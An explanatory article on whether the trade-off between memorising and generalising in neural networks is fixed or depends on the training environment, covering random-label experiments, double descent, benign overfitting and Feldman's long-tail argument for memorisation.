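# Is the trade-off between memorising and generalising fixed, or does it depend on the training environment?

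## What do memorising and generalising mean, and what would a fixed trade-off be?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a computer gives the network example inputs and changes the weights step by step until the outputs match the correct answers. Usually many different settings of the weights would fit the same examples. A memorising solution is a setting that works like a lookup table, storing each example separately, and is no help with other inputs. A generalising solution fits the examples through a rule that also holds for inputs that were not in the training examples.

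Useful systems often need both to memorise and to generalise. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives the example of a language model, which probably has to memorise the name of France's capital but does better to learn how to add than to memorise a list of sums. Machine-learning courses have nonetheless tended to teach that memorising and generalising are opposites, so a network that does more of one must do less of the other. This trade-off might be fixed for all learning machines, or it might depend on the training environment, meaning everything about the data and tasks a learner meets: how much data there is, how noisy and varied it is, how often each item recurs, and whether the tasks stay the same over time.

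### A table and a rule for the same sums

Clock arithmetic makes the difference between a table and a rule easy to measure. In addition modulo 113, one adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. A full table would need 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, one for each ordered pair. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, trained small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) on this and related tasks.

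A table needs one entry per pair. Each entry is one of 113 possible answers, so storing it takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The full table takes about 87,000 bits. Song and Ye (2026) calculate size the same way in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, where n examples with V possible answers take n·log₂V bits.

The rule is a program of a line or two, and it does not get longer as examples are added. DeMoss and colleagues trained their networks on a fifth of the addition pairs. A table of those examples takes about 17,000 bits, and a table of all the pairs takes five times as many. If the modulus is raised from 113 to 997, the full table grows to 994,009 entries and nearly ten million bits, while the program needs only three more bits to write the larger modulus.

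The minimum description length principle builds a general account of learning on this contrast. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, says the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe H and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe D with the help of H. A short loop can produce a string of 0001 repeated 2,500 times, whereas the shortest program for 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly just prints the string. A lookup table stores every data set in full, as if it had no more pattern than the coin tosses. This reduces L(D|H) to zero but increases L(H) by the same amount, so the total is no shorter than the raw data.

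The length of a program depends on the programming language, but Grünwald cites a theorem that the shortest programs in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data. With little data, that difference can outweigh everything else. Network weights are also poorly suited to expressing arithmetic, and the rule probably takes far more bits in weights than in ordinary code; Song and Ye did not measure its size. Still, the contrast appears in real networks. DeMoss and colleagues compressed their networks at intervals during training and found that the compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell when they learned the rule, sometimes long after they had fitted the training set (a delay that researchers call grokking).

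However, a short description does not guarantee a good rule. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that a network can compress its data by using an image's texture or background that happens to correlate with the correct label. A rule based on the background is short, but it fails when the backgrounds change.

### Errors, capacity and pressure

Training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source. A network overfits when it follows its training examples so closely that its test error rises. Grünwald illustrates this with curves. For any n points, some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through all of them, but it fits chance variation in the sample and typically lands far from new points. One source of such variation is label noise, which means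 training answers that are random or wrong and so follow no rule.

Capacity is the amount of arbitrary information a model can store in its weights. Researchers measure it by training a model on random data, which has no rule to find, so the model must have stored whatever it gets right. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models. Song and Ye measured 0.785 for small transformers on a different task. Even a tiny network could therefore hold the whole addition table, which would take about 24,000 weights at the higher rate and about 110,000 at the lower. But a network with room for the table does not necessarily memorise it. Some of Song and Ye's networks had more than enough capacity for a table of their training set and still reached high accuracy on unseen sums no later than on the training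 sums.

When both solutions fit, which one a network reaches depends partly on selection pressure, meaning anything in training that favours one solution over another that fits as well. The standard example is weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. DeMoss and colleagues explain its effect with a simplified weight that can take values up to λ in steps of δ. Such a weight holds log(λ/δ) bits, so weight decay reduces how much it can hold by lowering λ. The penalty does not guarantee a simple solution, because the network can still store detail in fine differences between small weights. But on the same sums, their networks learned the rule with weight decay or a stronger penalty, but not without a penalty.

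Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to find some solutions before others because of its architecture and optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes several possible biases. One is towards simple functions, which came up exponentially more often than complex ones when researchers drew a network's weights at random.

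### How to tell whether a model has memorised an example

High training accuracy does not show whether a model has memorised its training data or learned to generalise. Morris and colleagues remark that a language model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that equation. A model that knows how to add would therefore also get the equations in its training data right without memorising them.

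The usual measure therefore compares training with the example and training without it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorisation of example i as

mem(i) = P(model gets i right, trained with i) − P(model gets i right, trained without i)

where the probabilities run over the chance elements of training, such as the random starting weights. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the difference exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5.

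Two training procedures can both reach 100 per cent training accuracy and still have different scores on the sum 100 + 50 = 37. One produces a lookup table, which always answers 37 if the sum was in the training set and otherwise guesses, with a 1 in 113 chance of being right, so the score is 0.99. The other produces the rule, which gives 37 whether or not the sum was in the training set, so the score is 0. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" has a score close to 1 with a good classifier, because the classifier calls it a dog only if it trained on that picture.

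Averaged over all the training examples, the first probability is the training accuracy. The second is the accuracy on examples the model has not seen, which is the test accuracy (of a model trained on one fewer example, a negligible difference in a large set). The average memorisation score therefore equals the gap between training and test accuracy, as Feldman notes. A classifier with 100 per cent accuracy on its training set and 70 per cent on the test set has an average score of 0.3.

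Computing exact memorisation scores is impractical for most data sets because it requires new training runs for each example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that 50,000 examples would require millions of runs. They instead trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each picture, they compared the models that had seen it with those that had not. About 32 per cent of the pictures scored 0.3 or more. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image recognition in scientific fields, still uses the same definition, but applies it only to the hardest 5 per cent of the training examples and assumes that the rest differ little in memorisation.

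The score can miss a memorised example if the training set contains it twice. Removing one copy of an odd picture changes little, so both copies score near zero even though the model has stored them. The score also describes a training procedure, but often only one finished model is available to examine. For a single model, Morris and colleagues measure memorisation as the number of bits the trained model saves when encoding an example, beyond those already saved by a reference model of the same kind of data. A correct answer to "what is 2 to the power of 100?" then adds little to the count, because a good reference model can work it out too.

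### Three things a fixed trade-off could be

"The trade-off is fixed" can mean at least three different claims, and evidence against one of them need not touch the others.

- Claim A: the storage a model uses for examples is taken from the rule.
- Claim B: more memorisation means worse performance on new data.
- Claim C: a learner's preference for table or rule is the same whatever the data.

Claim A can be true and B false if a network has spare capacity and memorising uses only that. The reverse is also possible, because a stored wrong label might spoil the answers to similar inputs even in a network with plenty of spare capacity. B also concerns only new data. Farné and colleagues show how much this matters with a model in which a fraction of the training labels are random "facts" and the others follow a rule. In the training data, these facts are indistinguishable from label noise. They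 differ from noise only if the stored answers are needed later, and B doesn't measure recall, even when a model recalls every fact.

Claim C is interesting only for data that both a table and a rule can fit. If the answers are random, there is no rule, and any learner that fits them has to store them. Even with this restriction, C is stronger than the claim that a learner's inductive bias stays the same. Suppose a learner always ends up with whichever solution takes fewer bits, and that it needs 5,000 bits (an invented figure) to encode the rule for addition modulo 113. With 500 training examples, the table takes about 3,400 bits, so the learner ends up with the table. With 1,000, the table takes about 6,800 bits, so the learner ends up with the rule. The outcome changes at around 733 examples, even though the bias stays the same.

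### The classical case for A and B

A counting argument supports claim A. Weights hold a finite number of bits, and bits that record one thing cannot also record another. Farné and colleagues work out a case where this limit is severe. Their simplest learner is a perceptron, a single layer of weights that separates inputs with one flat boundary. A perceptron with exactly the right weights for the rule would get the random facts right only half the time, so it has to tilt its boundary away from the rule to fit them. They found no strength of weight penalty at which the perceptron did reasonably well on both the rule and the facts.

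Claim B draws on theorems from statistical learning theory, which have the general form

test error ≤ training error + a term for the model's complexity.

DeMoss and colleagues take a version of the inequality from Lotfi and colleagues in which the last term is roughly √(K/2n), where K is the length of the model's description in bits and n is the number of training examples. The inequality holds with high probability. For the addition table, K is 6.8n, so the term is about 1.85 at every n. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the inequality puts no useful limit on the table's error rate, however many examples it contains. For a rule of 500 bits, the term is about 0.3 with 2,554 examples and about 0.16 with 10,000.

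Older versions replace K with the flexibility of a whole class of models. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which the class can produce every possible labelling. These versions give no useful guarantee for a class flexible enough to fit any labelling of the training set. As Feldman describes it, the practical advice that followed was to tune the balance between complexity and training error until the model learns the patterns but does not fit the outliers and mislabelled points, since fitting each of those requires extra complexity.

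The theorems are correct, but they give only upper bounds on test error. When they don't guarantee a low test error, it may still be low. Claim B is the stronger claim that it will be worse. Experience with polynomials made that extra step look safe. It looked much less safe after Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks able to fit entirely random labels still did well on real ones.

### If the balance is not fixed

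The rival view is that the environment sets the balance, so the same learner will store its examples when they are few or random and find the rule when they are plentiful and varied. Taken strictly, this view also implies that two learners given the same data should strike the same balance, but they need not. Farné and colleagues gave their mixture of rules and facts to two models far more flexible than the perceptron, both mathematical limits of infinitely wide networks. One recalled the facts almost perfectly and kept a good grasp of the rule, while the other did not manage both at once. Capacity alone cannot explain this difference. The two models differed in the shape of the function that their units apply to the input.

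That result fits a mixed view, in which the environment and the learner together set the balance. In Farné and colleagues' equations, the two errors depend on the environment, through the share of facts and the amount of data, and on the learner, through the weight penalty, the loss function and the shape of the model. To tell the views apart, experiments must change the environment or the learner while holding the other fixed. Claim C is wrong if the balance moves when only the data change, and if it moves when only the learner changes, the environment doesn't set the balance alone.

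## Does fitting every training example, errors included, make a model worse on new data?

A direct test of Claim B, that more memorisation means worse performance on new data, is to make a network fit labels that follow no rule and compare it with the same network trained on real labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran this test on standard image networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*.

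### Networks trained on random labels

Their main data set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They gave every training picture a random label and left the network, optimiser and settings unchanged. A network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set. On test pictures it scored 9.78 per cent, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 per cent in training, and it classified 85.75 per cent of the test pictures correctly.

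The result was similar on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. A larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. When trained on the true labels without any penalties, the same network classified 59.8 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones.

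*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the results with random labels are evidence against the idea that training confines a network to simple functions, however many weights it has. A network confined in this way would have had a high training error on those labels. Explicit penalties do not explain the good results either. Random cropping and weight decay raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, and the network already did well without them.

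So a perfect fit does not make a network useless on new data, which rules out the strongest reading of claim B. A milder reading is that the network would have done better if training had stopped before it fitted every example. Zhang and colleagues recorded the best test accuracy during training. On ImageNet, the unpenalised network peaked at 63.16 per cent and ended at 59.80. With weight decay alone, it peaked at 72.57 and ended at 67.18. These peaks are slightly inflated because they were chosen using the test set. On CIFAR-10, the researchers saw no benefit from stopping early.

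In other runs, they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted every mixture perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. However, a set with more wrong labels also has fewer right ones to learn from, so we can't tell from this result how much of the increase came from fitting the wrong ones.

### Patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, came closer to isolating the effect of fitting wrong labels by following networks through training. They replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random ones. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the rest. The data were the same before and after the peak, so the fall is good evidence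 that fitting the random labels did harm.

The networks had learned the real patterns first. In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single pass through the data, and repeated this from 100 different random starts. They tracked 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many of them right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. When they replaced the pictures with random pixels, the examples differed in difficulty about as much as chance would predict. In a lookup table, no entry is easier to store than another, so the network must have been using patterns that the easy examples shared.

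Ordinary linear regression gives a simple reason for this order. Each step of gradient descent removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error along each direction in the data, and that fraction is proportional to how much the data vary along the direction. If a step removes 10 per cent of the error along one direction, it removes 0.1 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. After 50 steps, about half a per cent of the error remains along the first direction and 95 per cent along the second. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes a related result for deep linear networks, which have several layers but compute a linear function. It says that these networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. Random labels have no strong correlation with the inputs. As *Memorization vs. generalization in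 deep learning* explains, they spread the same total signal over many directions, each of which the network learns slowly.

Arpit and colleagues also found that on MNIST, the noisier the data, the larger the network had to be to reach its best validation accuracy. This does not fit the classical advice to restrict a model's capacity when data are noisy. They suggested that a larger network can fit the noise with less interference to what it learns from the rest of the data. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, however, they saw no relation between capacity and validation accuracy.

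### Double descent

If extra capacity can make memorising less harmful, the textbook U-shaped curve of test error against model size must be incomplete. In that curve, error falls as models become less simple, then rises once they start to overfit. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that error falls again past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit its training set exactly. They named this shape double descent.

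Their clearest case used 10,000 MNIST digits and a two-layer network whose first layer was random and fixed, so training adjusted only the output weights. Test error followed the U-shaped curve, rising to a peak at 10,000 features, one per training example, where the network could not classify new digits. With more features, the error fell below the lowest point of the U. A fully trained network with one hidden layer gave a similar curve on 4,000 digits, with its peak near 40,000 weights (the number of examples times the ten outputs), or about 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also showed double descent.

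Every model beyond the threshold fits its training set perfectly, so training error cannot explain why some do better than others on new data. Belkin and colleagues suggested that the size of the weights explains the difference. A model at the threshold typically has only one exact fit, which may need enormous weights on features that are barely present in the data. A larger model has many exact fits, and the usual training methods tend to find one with small weights. When Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve through ten points, the weights had a norm (overall length, suitably scaled) of about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000. The 4,000-feature curve was visibly smoother.

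A small norm is only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a minimum-norm method and got a test error of 1.2 per cent. When they passed the images through a standard filter before fitting, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error halved.

The threshold also depends on more than the number of weights. Belkin and colleagues' rule, which multiplies the number of examples by the number of outputs, would put it at around a billion weights for ImageNet, but Zhang and colleagues fitted nearly all of ImageNet's random labels with a far smaller network. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues accounted for this in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) by defining effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*,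 credit them with showing that the peak occurs where this complexity roughly equals the number of training examples. The peak appears as researchers vary the width of the network, the training time or the amount of data, and label noise makes it higher.

A network can fit more examples the longer it trains. A single run can therefore cross the threshold, with test error falling, rising as the network fits the noise, and then falling again. The decline in performance that Arpit and colleagues saw may be the middle stage, when test error rises. More data has the opposite effect to more training, because the model then needs more capacity to fit every example. Enlarging the training set can therefore bring a model that was well beyond the threshold back to it, and make the model worse on new data.

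Double descent went unnoticed for so long partly because the peak is narrow. Belkin and colleagues add that statisticians usually worked with a fixed set of features or with penalties, while neural network practitioners usually ended training once validation error stopped improving, and each of these habits hides the peak.

### Where the peak comes from

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the shape exactly for linear regression. In their simplest case, the features are uncorrelated and equally variable (isotropic). Each answer is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance s², and the true weights have squared length r². The learner chooses the weights with the smallest squared error on the training set. If several sets of weights fit exactly, it takes the one with the smallest length,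 which is also the one gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

Let g be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The excess error is the average squared difference between the prediction for a new input and its noise-free answer. For large models and data sets, it approaches

s²g/(1 − g) when g is below 1,

r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) when g is above 1.

The terms with s² are the error caused by noise. This error is largest when the training inputs barely differ along some direction. For example, if two training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), fitting both examples exactly requires the second weight to equal the difference between their answers divided by 0.1. An error of 0.1 in one answer therefore changes that weight by 1. The prediction for a new input (0, 1) is then off by 1, ten times the original error.

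For Gaussian inputs, a standard result is that the average damage with p parameters and n examples is s²p/(n − p − 1). This approaches s²g/(1 − g) as p and n grow, and it increases without limit as p approaches n because the inputs then barely vary along some directions. Once p exceeds n, the damage becomes s²n/(p − n − 1), which approaches s²/(g − 1). It shrinks as the model grows because the learner can spread each correction over more weights.

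The r² term is the error from the part of the rule that the learner misses. The smallest-norm solution is always a combination of the n training inputs, so it lies in a random n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional space. On average, that subspace contains a fraction n/p, or 1/g, of the squared length of the true weights, and the learner misses the rest, r²(1 − 1/g). Below the threshold, the inputs span the whole space, so the learner misses nothing.

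The table gives the excess error for r² = 5. Its last row adds a penalty on large weights, which comes up again below.

| Parameters per example (g) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise s² = 1 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Noise s² = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| No noise | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Noise s² = 1, best penalty | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

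The first row shows the peak and how more data can hurt. For a model with 100 parameters, going from 50 examples to 91 raises the error from 3.5 to about 10.5. With 200 examples, the error drops to 1.

With a tenth of the noise, the peak shrinks to a narrow spike around g = 1. Without noise it disappears, although every model with g above 1 still fits its training set exactly. The peak's height therefore depends on the training environment. The remaining error in the third row comes from having too few examples to determine the rule.

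Noise in this sense includes anything the model cannot express. If the answer depends on independent features that the model lacks, their contribution acts like random error. This could explain why Belkin and colleagues found a peak in test error on MNIST without adding any wrong labels.

### When the second descent goes lower than the first

In this simplest model, error in the second descent never falls as low as that of the best small model. With r² = 5 and s² = 1, the lowest error beyond the threshold is about 3.5, at g ≈ 1.8, and any model with g below about 0.77 does better. Predicting zero for every input would give an error of 5, so even the best large model improves on this only modestly. Hastie and colleagues show that if the noise is as strong as the signal, every model beyond the threshold does worse than predicting zero.

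Large models cannot achieve the lowest error here because the formula assumes that every model, however small, has all the relevant features. Hastie and colleagues therefore studied models that have only some of them. A larger model then includes features that a smaller one lacks, and if the missing features matter enough, the lowest error can occur beyond the threshold. The error rises again when the model becomes very large.

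The second descent helps most when all the features are noisy readings of a few hidden variables. Each new feature is then another reading of the same variables, and averaging the readings cancels their noise. For natural choices of the settings, Hastie and colleagues found that error keeps falling as the model grows beyond the threshold, and is lowest in the limit of infinite size. Photographs are arguably closer to this case than to the isotropic one, since a few objects and a light source determine thousands of pixels.

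These results are still about linear models whose features are fixed in advance. Hastie and colleagues describe when a wide neural network behaves like such a model, but this requires that its weights barely move during training. Most networks also learn their features, so the results for them could be considerably different.

### Data that make fitting noise harmless

Bartlett and colleagues asked more generally when a model can fit noisy answers exactly and still predict almost as well as possible, which they call benign overfitting. They answered the question for minimum-norm linear regression in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019). The answer depends on the covariance of the data, and specifically on its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances of the data along its main directions, strongest first. After setting aside the k strongest directions, they measure what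 is left with two effective ranks:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

If m directions remain and have equal variance, both ranks equal m. If a few of those directions account for most of the variance, both ranks are much smaller than m. When k = 0, the first rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) identifies this ratio as the usual effective rank in statistics.

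Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least some constant times the number of examples, n. Overfitting is benign if three ratios shrink to zero as n grows: r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*}. This means the data should have far fewer strong directions than examples, far more weak directions than examples, and little total variance in the weak directions compared with n. The learner can then find the rule in the strong directions and fit the noise using the weak ones.

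For example, a dataset might have 1,000 training examples, ten directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.00001. The strong and weak directions each have a total variance of 10, so r₀ = 20 and r₀/n = 0.02. The count k* is 10, so k*/n = 0.01. The million weak directions have equal variance, so R₁₀ is a million and n/R₁₀ = 0.001.

The last ratio, n/R₁₀, describes how much memorised errors affect predictions on new inputs. To fit the error in one training answer, the learner adds a correction along that example's pattern in the weak directions. This pattern has a squared length of about 10, and its overlap with a new input's pattern is typically about 0.01, positive or negative, so the correction changes the new prediction by only about a thousandth of the original error. A thousand such corrections mostly cancel. Their combined squared effect is n/R₁₀ times the noise variance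 s², or about 0.001 s², so memorising every error hardly changes the model's answers to new inputs.

With a million equally strong directions, fitting the noise would affect predictions just as little, but r₀/n would be 1,000 and the model would fail to learn the rule. In Hastie and colleagues' formula, the excess error likewise approaches r² when g is very large. Benign overfitting therefore needs an environment whose directions differ in strength. Bartlett and colleagues also show that if the covariance stays fixed while the data set grows, only a narrow range of slowly decaying eigenvalue sequences allows benign overfitting.

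*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* roughly describes benign overfitting as distorting a model's answers only near the memorised examples, and harmful overfitting as distorting them everywhere. Storing unusual cases can even help if they recur in new data. Overfitting can also harm models very different from linear regression, such as the image generators studied in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026).

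### Penalties that remove the peak

The last row of the table keeps the noise at s² = 1 but changes the learner, which has been the same so far. It uses ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared norm of the weights to the average squared error, a penalty equivalent to weight decay. With λ set to its best value, the peak disappears. At g = 1.1 the error falls from 10.5 to 2.0, and at g = 1, where the unpenalised error is unbounded, it is about 1.8.

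Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that for certain linear models with isotropic data, test performance never gets worse as the model or the data set grows if the best penalty is used. In experiments with neural networks, they found that a well-tuned penalty also reduced double descent.

The best penalty depends on the environment. In the isotropic model it is λ = g·s²/r², so it is stronger when the data are noisier. Hastie and colleagues show that ridge regression with this penalty beats the exact fit at every model size and noise level, so fitting all the noise always makes predictions on new data worse in this environment. But when the features are readings of a few hidden variables and the model is large enough, the best penalty shrinks to zero and the exact fit is optimal. Claim B is therefore true in the first environment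 and false in the second, even when the penalty is chosen perfectly.

Other training choices also affect the balance between memorising and generalising in neural networks. Arpit and colleagues compared several ways of discouraging memorisation on CIFAR-10. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most effective at keeping networks from fitting random labels while preserving their accuracy on real ones. Johannsen (2026) reports in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that networks trained on smaller batches of examples had lower test error, by 1.61 percentage points in one comparison. The effect is small and comes from a single-author preprint, but both runs used the same data.

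### Every network memorises noise differently

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starts on the same CIFAR-10 pictures. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed about new pictures. Networks trained on one shared set of random labels, which they could only memorise, agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures but disagreed about new ones, and grew more confident in their conflicting answers as training went on. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had similarly concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

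If networks make different errors on new data, averaging their predictions should cancel many of those errors. Cheng and Spiegel tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks of different widths, comparing ordinary training with an average over eight runs of a sampling method. The method adds noise to the training steps so that each run visits many plausible settings of the weights. With 20 per cent of the labels random, ordinary networks showed the usual peak in test loss, while the averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

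When labels are fully random, the best possible prediction assigns each of the ten classes the same probability, for a loss of log 10, or about 2.303. Near the threshold, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they were confident and usually wrong. The averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303. So most of the peak in this experiment came from relying on one fit when many others matched the data equally well.

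Averaging is not the only difference in this comparison, because the sampling method also favours small weights. Averaging ordinary networks gave a less clear result. With 20 per cent noise, averaging 32 or more networks stopped the error from rising between two widths near the peak. With fully random labels, the loss still rose between the two widths compared, even when averaging 16 networks.

Cheng and Spiegel explain the peak with an upper bound on test loss, taken from the theory of data compression. One term in the bound grows with the range of functions the model can express. Another is the penalty for using a single best-fitting model instead of an average over plausible ones, and they attribute much of the peak to it. But the bound doesn't give the actual loss of a deep network, and the penalty has no simple expression for such networks. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*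 notes that another recent set of compression-based bounds still favours models with fewer parameters, although larger ones do better in practice.

Attri and Guth found that networks memorising random labels needed to see each example fewer times when the training set was larger. This suggests that memorisation is not like filling in a table, because if a network stored each label separately, the number of times would not depend on the size of the set. To fit 95 per cent of n examples, their networks needed about a + b/n passes through the data, where a was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones, and b was about 75,000 for both. By this formula, random labels take about 59 passes in a set of 3,125 pictures but only 36 in a set of 50,000. The effect persisted when they replaced the pictures with random pixels, as long as they did not also increase the batch size and learning rate for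 larger sets. They do not yet know what causes it.

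## When does a model have to memorise in order to do well?

Memorising random labels doesn't help a network on new data. But real training sets also contain unusual examples with correct labels, such as a bird photographed from an odd angle. Feldman argued that when such examples make up enough of the data, a learner has to memorise them to get close to the lowest possible error. On data like these, the opposite of claim B is true, because a learner that memorises less does worse on new examples.

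### Why a learner cannot skip the odd examples

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups. The class "bird", for example, includes many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail.

In a training set of n examples, some subgroups appear exactly once. Feldman calls these examples singletons. If nothing else in the data predicts a singleton's label, the learner can get it right only by memorising it. A subgroup that makes up about 1/n of the population will supply about one in n new examples, so memorising its label improves accuracy by roughly 1/n. Memorising the label of a far rarer subgroup gains almost nothing. But both kinds of subgroup appear once in the training set, so the learner cannot tell them apart and has to memorise both to be sure of keeping the useful labels.

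Feldman's theorem puts a price on each singleton that the learner gets wrong:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of singletons it gets wrong)

τ = E[p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here p is the frequency of a subgroup, and the averages are over the possible frequencies. The chance that a subgroup appears exactly once is proportional to p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once.

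Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent of the examples are singletons and τ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15 per cent, and a learner that guesses on the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

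### A head, a tail and a flattened tail

A smaller invented case shows where the loss of accuracy comes from. Suppose a learner has 1,000 training pictures in two classes, and a coin toss decided the class of each subgroup, so there is no rule to find. Ten common subgroups (the head) each supply 5 per cent of pictures, and another 300 (the tail) each supply 0.1 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent come from 200,000 very rare subgroups, each supplying one picture in a million.

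A tail subgroup has a 37 per cent chance of appearing exactly once, so about 110 of them do. About 200 oddities also appear once, for a total of 310 singletons. A learner that memorises all the singletons makes mistakes only on subgroups it has never seen. These make up 31 per cent of new pictures, and it guesses wrong on half of them, so its error is 15.5 per cent. A learner that also guesses on the singletons gets half the new pictures from those 110 subgroups wrong. Each subgroup makes up 0.1 per cent of new pictures, so this adds 5.5 percentage points to the error.

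The table shows what happens if the 300 tail subgroups merge into 30 larger ones, or break up into 300,000 more oddities.

| Source of the middle 30 per cent of pictures | Singletons | Error if memorised | Error if guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 subgroups of 0.1 per cent | 310 | 15.5% | 21.0% |
| 30 subgroups of 1 per cent | 200 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 300,000 subgroups of one in a million | 500 | 25.0% | 25.0% |

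Both changes remove the benefit of memorising. In the second row, each merged subgroup appears about ten times, so no single example matters much. In the third row, half the training set consists of singletons, but their subgroups almost never come up again. The benefit of memorising therefore depends on how much of the data comes from subgroups with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman proves that ignoring singletons adds negligible error when there are no such subgroups.

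Since the critical frequency is 1/n, more data can also remove the need to memorise. Feldman calculated how much accuracy drops when every memorisation score is capped at 0.5, in a ten-class problem with 5,000 subgroups and Zipf frequencies. The drop was about 3.5 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 1.5 with 50,000. With 50,000 examples and 25,000 subgroups, it was 3.1. The drop therefore shrinks with more data and grows with more subgroups, both of which are properties of the environment.

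The argument still holds when some labels are wrong. If one label in ten is wrong in the invented case, a stored singleton label is right 90 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a guess. Guessing then lowers accuracy by 4.4 points instead of 5.5, so the best learner still stores the singleton labels, including about 31 wrong ones. Storing wrong labels has no benefit in the common subgroups, because each has about 50 examples and the learner can infer the correct label from the other examples. Memorising a wrong label there can do harm.

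The argument assumes that the learner can't find a rule for the labels. In the table of sums modulo 113, every pair of numbers in the training set is a singleton, but a network that has learned to add gets them right without storing any. Feldman's result also applies when the labels follow a rule that is too hard for the learner to compute. Whether an example needs memorising therefore depends partly on the learner.

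### What happens without the memorised pictures

If the theory describes real networks, some memorised training pictures should each improve accuracy on a few similar test pictures. Feldman and Zhang looked for such training pictures using the same models they had used to estimate memorisation, each trained on a random 70 per cent of the data. They measured a training picture's influence on a test picture as the share of models that classified the test picture correctly when trained with the training picture, minus the share that did so when trained without it.

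They also retrained networks without the memorised pictures. Removing the 32 per cent of ImageNet with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing as many pictures at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, and removing a picture prevents a network not only from memorising it but also from learning any shared patterns from it.

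Feldman and Zhang used influence estimates to find pairs in which a memorised training picture (one with a memorisation score of at least 0.25) raised accuracy on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. They found only 35 in MNIST, whose digits vary little and have many examples per class. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test pictures, 774 of which depended on a single training picture.

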